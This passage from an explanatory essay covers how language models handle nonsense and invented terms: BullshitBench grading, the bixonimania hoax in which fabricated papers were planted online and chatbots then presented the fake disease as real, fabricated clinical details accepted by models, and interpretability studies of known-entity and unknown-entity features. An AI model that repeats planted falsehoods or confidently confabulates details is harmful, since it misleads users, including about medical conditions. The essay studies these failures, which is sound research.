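This is also the basis of Ashita Orbis's main objection, which is that the charts label the score a "detection rate" but the grades depend on how a model responds after detecting something. The judges are instructed to give 0 to an answer that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then proceeds.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was asked about the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. It replied that fiduciary intensity was not a standard legal term but could be defined as the degree to which a passage requires good faith, prudence and loyalty from the board. It then built a scoring framework on that definition. All three judges graded the answer red. PhantomBench's judge would probably have counted the opening as abstention, because the model offered an interpretation without claiming the term was real.

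The fiduciary answer also shows how knowing the words can make confabulation more convincing. The model's account of "fiduciary" had a real basis, since good faith, prudence and loyalty are roughly what the law expects of directors. Only the idea of measuring it paragraph by paragraph was unfounded, and a reader wouldn't discover that by checking the legal vocabulary, whereas a search for an invented word would return no results.

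To see how common such cases are, Ashita Orbis searched the red answers for phrases like "nonsensical" and "not a real concept". About 6% (194 of 3,242) contained one. That may be an undercount, since only a third of the green answers contained these phrases, though all of them rejected the premise. Another 19% or so of the red answers used words like "metaphor" or "translate", but these words were more common in red answers than in green ones, so they are poor evidence that a model detected the nonsense.

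Ashita Orbis is right about the label "detection rate", but the objection does little to change the ranking because the correction is small next to the gap between the companies. If the 6% moved from red to amber, Google's average would rise from 0.627 to 0.677, OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782, and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. The benchmark already grades a response amber if it notices a problem and engages anyway, so the dispute is partly about where to draw the line between amber and red.

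A weaker argument in the critique is that reasoning lowers scores partly by making answers longer, because the judges mark down an answer whose helpful content outweighs its objection. With more reasoning, Claude models wrote 47 fewer characters on average and other models 155 more. Those changes are small, since answers average about 1,500 characters for Claude and around 4,000 for the others. The correlation between change in length and change in score was −0.379, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. Accepting the premise could also be what makes an answer longer, because it gives the model more to write about.

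One of the critique's examples supports the same conclusion. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered a legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", answered it using theories from psychology, and got 0. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the longer answer, but praising the question and then answering it looks much more like accepting the premise than recognizing it as nonsense.

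Ashita Orbis acknowledges that there is also a good reason to grade only what the user sees. Someone who asks about a fabricated medical concept and receives a treatment protocol may follow it, even if doubts appeared in the model's reasoning. Gostev does not seem to have answered the critique directly, but his project page describes a combined aim of detecting nonsense, calling it out and not continuing with it. In his talk he was stricter than his own grades, calling even some of the green answers "a little bit shaky" because they still tried to accommodate the question.

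### What a fairer test would need

The critique proposes two scores, one for whether the answer shows any sign of recognising the nonsense and one for how clearly it tells the user. This would distinguish Gemini 2.0 Flash's fiduciary answer from one that never questioned the term. It would not fix the larger problem that all 100 questions are meant to be nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, as it would on PhantomBench.

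Adding questions that sound odd but make sense, preferably in the same vocabulary, would fix this. "Does the layout of an invoice affect how soon customers pay it?" would pair well with the EBITDA question, since a model that rejected both would be reacting to the mention of invoices. The d′ measure from the over-claiming research would then apply, with objections to nonsense counted as hits and objections to sensible questions as false alarms. A model that rejected 91% of the nonsense questions and 5% of the sensible ones would have a d′ of about 3.0. If it rejected 60% of the sensible ones instead, its d′ would be only 1.1, but its BullshitBench score would be the same.

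The computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a mix of questions with known answers, meaningful questions it couldn't be expected to answer (such as the name of Abraham Lincoln's barber), and pure nonsense. GPT-3 seemed to tell the three kinds apart better than chance, but not reliably, and Davis noted that the sample was very small.

Davis also told GPT-3 in advance that some questions would be nonsense and gave it a phrase to use for them. BullshitBench measures whether a model objects without such a warning. Running the same questions with and without the warning would help separate a failure to recognise nonsense from a failure to mention it. A model that objects only when warned can recognise the nonsense, so its answers without the warning don't show that it was fooled by the jargon.

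## Bixonimania: a disease invented in planted papers

Jung and Gonen discarded any invented term that already appeared in their collection of texts, whereas Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, deliberately put one online. She and her team invented a disease, bixonimania, and posted texts about it to see whether chatbots would pick them up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that few of her students, and few people even within AI, understood where language models get their text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007. She expected universities and named researchers to count as credible sources, so she invented a university and a researcher.

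### The planted texts

The word "bixonimania" first appeared in March 2024, in a Medium blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" On 26 April, Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed, posted *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024). The paper describes bixonimania as a pink discolouration of the eyelids that affects about 1 in 90,000 people and may be linked to blue light. It also reports that a computer program detects the condition with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, reports a randomised trial in which people spent up to 12 hours a day near a blue lamp for four weeks, and the pigmentation around their eyes rose by 15%.

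Both papers contain many signs that they are fake. Google Translate renders the name of their lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". The first paper describes its 92% figure as impressive "as this entire paper is made up", and the participants in the second are "fifty made-up individuals". The listed funder is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, credited "for its work in advanced trickery", and the first paper's acknowledgements include a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise. Other signs require some scientific knowledge to spot. The papers put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The trial also reports a stronger effect in Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.

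Hardly any of this is in the first paper's abstract. Preprints.org also had a page for *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* with only the abstract and publication details. A person or program that read only that page would have seen the 1 in 90,000 figure and no sign of a hoax except the wavelengths.

Chatbots were describing the disease as real by April 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot said that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that "Bixonimania is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some questions named the disease, while others only asked about eyelid discolouration from blue light.

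A user who described only symptoms had to give more information to get the diagnosis. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she mentioned pink eyelids, the chatbot first raised conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time at a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses.

In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. In their discussion, Banchhor et al. describe bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cite the fake trial. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. Chris Stokel-Walker gave a full account in *Nature*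 on 7 April, and three days later Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content". After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers.

### What the name suggests

The name alone should have raised doubts. In medicine, the ending "-mania" is used for psychiatric conditions such as kleptomania, the urge to steal. A discolouration of the eyelids would normally have a name like periorbital melanosis, the term Banchhor and colleagues use for dark circles. "Bixoni" has no obvious medical meaning.

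Bixonimania is a more useful test than most invented terms because its name, like an opaque idiom, gives no clue to its meaning. A model could work out a reasonable meaning for "levamisole dermatitis" from its parts, but a model guessing from the word "bixonimania" would probably come up with some kind of compulsion, not a condition involving eyelids or screens. So when a chatbot connected bixonimania with blue light, the connection almost certainly came from a planted text or from the user's own question. When a user mentioned only blue light and eyelids, the chatbot must have found the name somewhere other than the question.

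### Repeating a source and adding to it

Commentators often classify the case as hallucination. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, uses it as a striking example in a passage on hallucinations, factual errors and trouble telling trustworthy information from fabrication. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* groups it with AI hallucinations, state disinformation and everyday lies.

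A chatbot can get bixonimania wrong either by accurately repeating a planted paper's false claims or by confabulating, that is, adding a symptom, a figure or some advice that no source contains. De Boer and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition of confabulation. Better filtering of sources would have kept bixonimania out of the answers, but it would not stop a model from inventing details about diseases nobody has described.

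The fake papers are specific enough to test this distinction. A chatbot that gave the prevalence as 1 in 90,000, or said that wearing blue-light-filtering glasses for two weeks brings relief, would be repeating the first paper. One that put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres would almost certainly be copying, because ordinary accounts of blue light would not contain that mistake. A claim that bixonimania runs in families would be an addition, since neither paper mentions inheritance, though a Medium post might.

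The published answers are harder to sort because they are so short:

- Copilot's "relatively rare" agrees with the first paper, which opens by calling the disease rare. It is also what a model might infer after finding almost nothing written about a disease.
- Gemini's link to blue light is in the first paper too, but its certainty is not. That paper describes only "a potential link" and calls the exact cause elusive. The fake trial makes a stronger causal claim, but it appeared in May, too late to be the source. Gemini may have dropped the hedge itself or found a firmer statement on Medium.
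- ChatGPT's answers survive in Smithsonian magazine only as a paraphrase, which is too little to compare with the papers.

None of the three is a clear case of confabulation, then, and the first two look mostly like repetition.

The early answers also provide almost no evidence about parametric knowledge. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model, so a chatbot that described bixonimania in April 2024, weeks after the word first appeared, had most likely found it by searching the web. Copilot was built around Microsoft's Bing search engine. The Medium posts were the only texts available until the first paper went online on April 26. Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment largely as a lesson about training data, and by 2025 models may well have learned the word in training. But the early answers show how little search systems checked their sources.

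A model did not report its source accurately if it had the full text of the first paper but left out the most important sentence, the admission that the paper was made up. The mistake was less serious if the model had only the abstract. Without a record of what each chatbot retrieved, we cannot tell which happened.

The same test works on people. Banchhor and colleagues' sentence in *Cureus* mostly summarizes the fake trial fairly, but it adds that research on the mechanism "is underway", while the trial's abstract says only that further research "is warranted". A person or a writing tool changed a stock call for more research into a claim that the research was already happening. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, which is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after comparison.

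The academic format probably helped the fake papers too. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested 20 language models on false medical claims in more than 3.4 million queries. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the claims came from real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths on Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. heise online's *Medical False Statements* summarizes the result as models trusting doctors more than social media. This evidence is indirect because the researchers gave the models the false text, whereas models had to find the bixonimania papers themselves. It still supports Osmanovic Thunström's decision to invent a university.

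### Invented details in patient notes

The bixonimania experiment produced striking quotations, but it didn't measure how often models accepted the invented disease, and it had no comparison condition. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai ran a more controlled test using 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated detail. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the study was published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives as examples a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Nobody had planted papers about these terms, so a model that explained them as real had no source to repeat.

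Six models treated the fabrication as real in 50% to 82% of cases. One described the nonexistent Helkand Disease as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea", though nothing in the name suggests this. If the patient had diarrhoea, the model could have taken that detail from the case, but that would not explain "genetic".

Omar and colleagues then repeated the test with a warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. According to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, the warning reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The models tested included DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers conclude that one misleading phrase can prompt a confident and entirely wrong answer.

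BullshitBench lacks this comparison. A later test suggests that the warning can have a much larger effect on a newer model. *New Model, Old Risks* reran the fabricated-detail test with GPT-5 and reports that it adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, against 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a single cautionary prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%.

| Fabricated details accepted (%) | No warning | With warning |
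|---|---|---|
| Six models, average (Omar and colleagues) | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-5 (*New Model, Old Risks*) | 65 | 7.67 |

So GPT-5 could avoid nearly nine in ten of its failures when prompted to be careful. It could probably tell that "serum neurostatin" was unfamiliar but didn't check by default, perhaps because a doctor's notes don't normally need auditing. Some of the improvement may come from general caution, though, and testing for that would require giving the model the same warning with cases whose details are all genuine.

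In a separate test, the problem persisted with search turned off. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which included something invented, such as a bracket system or a reference attributed to a real author. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

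Their headline figure, that 89.8% of the 500 answers contained a hallucination, is a poor guide to how often models accept invented things. Most of it comes from citations that the researchers' software couldn't verify, and some of those may be real. A more relevant figure is that 98 answers described a nonexistent appliance or device at length without a single hedge. Only the 45 questions with a fabricated element could produce such an answer, and the five models gave 225 answers to those questions, so the rate was at least 44%. This figure is approximate because the researchers detected hedges with a list of 36 wording patterns. The models had no web access, so they can't have been repeating a page they had just found.

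### When an invented term stops being invented

Bixonimania now has an encyclopaedia entry and coverage in several magazines, so a model trained on those texts may recall the hoax, as it might with the badger saying. A test that treated every explanation of bixonimania as confabulation would mark that correct answer wrong. A newer model that calls the disease fake may only have been trained on texts about this hoax, so its answer doesn't show that it can spot other fake diseases.

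A test therefore has to check separately whether a model has seen a term and whether the term names something real.

| | Names something real | Names nothing real |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has seen it** | Conjunctivitis: explain it | Bixonimania, since 2024: explain that it is a hoax |
| **Model has not seen it** | A disease first described after training ended: admit not knowing it | A term made up this morning: admit not knowing it, or doubt that it exists |

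A model working from memory can't easily tell the two cases in the bottom row apart, so it would be wrong to require a flat denial in one and forbid it in the other. "I don't know this term" is a correct answer in both. Searching a collection of texts, as Jung and Gonen did, helps show which row a term belongs in, but it can't establish which column, because a search in May 2024 would have found two papers about bixonimania.

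Publishing a test also starts to make it less reliable. "Helkand Disease" now appears in news stories together with the false description that a model gave it. HealthDay immediately adds that none of this is true, but a system that stores or retrieves the page in fragments could keep the description without the correction, much as the abstract of the first bixonimania paper circulated without the paper's jokes. A model that now calls Helkand Disease a genetic disorder of the gut may therefore be repeating another model's confabulation. Anyone who reuses the term should first search for it and read what the results claim, and should also record whether the model could search.

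## Familiar and unfamiliar names inside the model

Every test so far has judged a model by what it writes. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it processes a question, before it starts writing the answer. If those numbers differ between a famous name and an invented one, the model contains some information about the limits of its knowledge, even if its answer shows no doubt.

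### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer updates the list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and the final list determines which token comes next. Anyone with the model's weights can read these numbers, but a single number seldom has a clear meaning because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

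A feature is a pattern across many of the numbers that corresponds to something a person can name, such as basketball or the French language. The list of numbers marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, and it is active when the point lies far enough along that direction.

A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

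x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the model's list of numbers at one token, each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt list and the amount of feature activity used to build it. The second penalty keeps most of the a's at zero, which makes the remaining features easier to interpret. People label the features after looking at the texts that activate them, so a label such as "known entity" is an interpretation.

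To strengthen or suppress a feature, which researchers call steering, they add a multiple of its direction to the activations and let the model continue from the altered numbers:

new x = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Steering is useful because a feature can be active on unfamiliar names without affecting the answer.

### Directions for known and unknown names

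Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to test whether a model's activations distinguish names it has facts about from names it doesn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had two of Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledged that some correct answers might have been guesses.

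For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of the name:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that was active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. For features that respond to unknown entities, the score is the rate on unknown entities minus the rate on known ones. Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that worked for every type of entity, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top ones.

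The best of these features were in the middle layers and were active almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities. In the smaller Gemma model, the unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and to a film called *20 Angry Men*. All the words in the film's title are common, so the feature must respond to something other than rare words. It was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

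They then steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma model as it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. The unaltered model declined some of them. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them, and it also declined to answer about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could cause confabulation. The model normally declined to answer about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when this feature was strengthened.

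The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, before Google trained it to act as an assistant. The features still controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that assistant training used an existing signal. The unknown-entity feature also interfered with recall. Some parts of the model normally attend to a name and carry facts about it to the end of the prompt, and strengthening the feature reduced their attention to the name.

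Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector about twice as long as its entire activation vector at those layers, which puts the model far outside its normal range. The result shows that the unknown-entity direction can cause refusals, but it is weaker evidence of how much the direction contributes to them in ordinary use. A better test of that was to alter the weights so that the model could no longer add anything to its activations along this direction, which sharply reduced refusals.

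### Batkin, Jordan and Karpathy

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates part of Haiku's computation with 30 million features, and used it to map how features promoted or suppressed one another on a given prompt. The replacement is imperfect, so they treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Haiku itself.

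The main example was an invented name, Michael Batkin. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, Haiku continued with "pickleball". Naming a sport is reasonable for a system that predicts text, because such a sentence nearly always continues with one. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

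At the start of the chat reply, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. The "can't answer" features are active when Haiku says it lacks information or questions a user's premise. Here they received input from features that respond to any text in chat format, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthened them further.

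Michael Jordan's name activated features specific to him, which activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, which is active by default, and Haiku answered "Basketball". On this account, Haiku declines to answer about Batkin because nothing in the name suppresses the default refusal, so it doesn't have to detect that Batkin is invented.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the Batkin question. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. The account also predicts that activating the unfamiliar-name features would make Haiku decline the Jordan question, but it did not. Most interventions had to be much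 stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tested the same two names on the smaller Gemma model. Without steering, the model's top prediction was basketball for Jordan, at 72.8%, and golf for Batkin, at 12.1%. According to the post's summary, adding Jordan's features to the Batkin sentence at double strength raised basketball from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. In Haiku, the "known answer" features produced random sports, probably because they signal only that an answer is available. The features specific to Jordan seem to supply the answer as well.

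Haiku also made errors without any steering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy did not write this paper, which is one of the most famous in deep learning. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

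Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan example were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. Substantially suppressing them in the Karpathy question strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made Haiku decline. So Haiku seems to have answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it had no correct title to give. TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, an interview with one of Batson's co-authors, describes recognition and recall as separate circuits. A model that recognises a name has stored something about the person, but not necessarily the information needed to answer the question.

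Lindsey and colleagues interpret the wrong title as a plausible guess based on Karpathy's field. Haiku could also have mixed up stored facts, since Karpathy co-wrote another well-known paper about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The experiment better explains why Haiku attempted an answer than why it chose this title.

The Karpathy error may also help explain the results on professional nonsense. BullshitBench's question about invoices and EBITDA contains only concepts a model has facts about, so it may activate enough "known answer" features to suppress a refusal, even though the connection between those concepts is baseless. This is only a hypothesis, and the *20 Angry Men* result is some evidence against it, because that title's unfamiliar combination of familiar words did activate Gemma's unknown-entity feature.

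### Recognising a name without having the facts

Karpathy is a single example, but Brzezinka (2026) measured both recognition and accuracy on a larger set of names in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* Brzezinka tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model received 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

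A simple classifier trained on the models' activations distinguished famous names from invented ones before the models began to answer, with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A cruder measure, based only on how widely activity spreads across the neurons, scored at least 0.95. It also separated famous names from obscure real ones, scoring at least 0.96. The signal therefore reflects how familiar a name is, and low familiarity is not evidence that a person doesn't exist.

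Even the smallest model had almost perfect recognition, but its descriptions were less accurate. Brzezinka had each model describe each of the 42 famous athletes five times, using one sentence each time. The table shows how many athletes each model described correctly all five times.

| Bielik model | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
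| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict figures are somewhat too low because the grader could fail an answer just for being cut off at the length limit. The lenient grader did not penalise answers for being cut off, but still counted significant invented achievements as errors. The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added false honours, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A reader who knew of Lewandowski would recognise most of such a sentence and might well trust the rest.

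Telling correct descriptions of famous athletes from false ones was much harder than telling famous names from invented ones. The classifier's best score was 0.93, but its results were inconsistent across models and grading thresholds, and in one case it did worse than its chance benchmark. Comparing the meanings of five answers to the same question worked better at identifying false descriptions than measuring how widely activity spreads, with scores of up to 0.87, but it scored only 0.71 to 0.83 at detecting invented names. Ferrando and colleagues also had difficulty predicting wrong answers. Their best feature, which responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain things, scored 0.73.

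The Bielik models also barely used the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. Haiku has a similar signal and does decline to answer about Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues attribute such refusals to assistant training, so the most likely difference is that Bielik's training never connected unfamiliarity to refusal. A model can therefore answer confidently about an invented person even when its activations clearly mark the name as unfamiliar.

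### Guessing from the sound of a name

Once a model has begun to answer, it can base its answer on the name itself. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed this for BERT, an early Google language model that fills in blanks in sentences. Asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT answered French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it answered Italian. It gave Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all French-speaking actors.

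The correct answer about Marais is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, since the model could have guessed it from "Jean" alone. LAMA, a popular test of the facts that language models store, had this problem because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. Poerner and colleagues made a harder version, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), by removing questions in two steps.

They first deleted every question whose answer appeared in the subject's name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, they then prompted BERT to predict the answer from each part of the name. For example, they deleted the question about Jean Marais's native language if French was among BERT's top three predictions for the language in which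 "Jean" is a common name. This removed 58% of the native-language questions.

The average score of the smaller BERT model fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second, a loss of nearly a third. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop, because the score of a comparison model fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. Poerner and colleagues had built this version of BERT to receive a numerical summary of the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia, in place of the written name. The two models had seemed equally knowledgeable on the original test, but they differed by eight points once the questions with helpful names were removed.

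BERT might have known that Marais spoke French as well as being able to infer it, so the deletions don't show that it guessed on every question they removed. *BERT-kNN* (2020) went further and concluded that BERT's knowledge is "mainly based on guessing", because BERT was trained on Wikipedia but couldn't recall facts that a search of Wikipedia recovered. That is good evidence that BERT failed to store or retrieve many facts, but weaker evidence that it guessed the answers it got right, because it still scored about 20% on the questions that remained after Poerner and colleagues removed those with obvious cues.

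Newer models know far more, so researchers need a way to tell whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but follows a stronger association instead. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests this with questions that have two plausible candidates, one correct and one a distractor. It also checks, separately for each candidate, whether the model can answer questions about the relevant facts. If it can, a wrong choice is not simply due to a lack of knowledge. In an extension covering athletes, musicians and buildings, a strong model passed these checks for 425 of the 500 questions in each category.

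The main set of questions is about scientists, and all eight model settings in the study got the same ten questions wrong. In one of these, the correct answer was Jennifer Doudna and the distractor was Frances Arnold. Both have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and any capable model will recognise both names, so familiarity doesn't help it choose between them. These errors have more to do with what a model associates with a famous name than with how the name sounds, and a test that used only invented names would not reveal them.

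### Reasoning models and the reliability of the tools

None of these experiments examined the activations of a reasoning model, and there seems to be no published replication of the Batkin and Karpathy experiments in one. A reasoning trace could make a refusal more or less likely. It gives the model more chances to detect that it has found no facts about a name, but it also introduces related people and subjects that the model recognises, any of which might help to suppress a refusal.

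Evidence from answers alone suggests that the effect varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) asked models to list facts about 500 people, places and other things. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 stated 30.6% of the facts it should have, up from 17.2%, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. It left 90 of the 500 blank at low effort and 15 at high effort. More effort made little difference to the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus may have recognised more names after reasoning about them, or it may just have become more inclined to answer. Jung and Gonen likewise leave open why the reasoning models in PhantomBench so often explained invented terms.

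The same study asked three models about 100 things that don't exist. GPT-5.4 accepted 22 of them as real and stated facts about them, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. But DeepSeek invented around 45 facts for each one it accepted, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.4 and 7 for Llama. A model's tendency to accept invented names is evidently different from its tendency to make up details about them, and the features that switch off a refusal would explain only why it accepts the names.

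There are also doubts about the tools. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their maps for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes the usual reason for using sparse autoencoders, arguing that neurons are mostly understandable without them. The finding about familiar names doesn't depend on autoencoders, because Brzezinka detected familiarity in Bielik without one.

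Both of the groups behind this research have since changed direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes two of Ferrando's co-authors, announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team is also shifting, from trying to fully explain how models work to safety research that can help within 18 months. He attributes this partly to newer models doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which may make their reasoning traces less useful for catching problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

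*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions are also fluent text from a language model, so they could contain confabulation. If a description included recognition of Karpathy's name, researchers would still need to suppress that recognition in the model and see whether the answer changed.

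## How reasoning recovers facts a model has stored

Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Karpathy's name but named the wrong paper. Conversely, a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored. Writing a reasoning trace first often helps it recall the fact, so a long, rambling trace about an obscure person or term can end with the model recalling a real fact.

It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model recall a fact. Reasoning helps with arithmetic because each step supplies something the next step needs, but a question such as "Who is the author of this book?" has no steps, and a model that hasn't stored the name can't deduce it.

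In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps with such questions anyway. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, and so the same stored knowledge. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, about 90% of which need only one fact. The rest came from EntityQuestions and asked for a product's maker, a musician's label, a book's author or a person's spouse. These questions have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

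### Measuring what a model can reach

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't separate a fact that a model rarely produces from one that it doesn't have. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of being right, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A fact that a model produces in 1% of attempts adds almost nothing to its single-attempt accuracy, but has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance of producing the fact is zero, more attempts never help. Single-attempt accuracy measures what a user will probably get, while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is closer to a measure of what the model can produce at all when k is large.

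Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap between scores with and without reasoning often widened with more attempts, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the score nearly doubled. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, but there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

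Pass@k can overstate knowledge, because a model that guesses years within a likely range will often hit the right one in 100 attempts. Reasoning could raise the score just by making those guesses more varied. Pass@k can also understate knowledge. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 answers to each question, then trained the models on other facts with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. After training, the models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions on which all 128 earlier attempts had failed.

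### Filler text and related facts

One explanation is that a longer trace gives the model more computation in which to find the fact, whatever the trace contains, because the model does a certain amount of computation for each token. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

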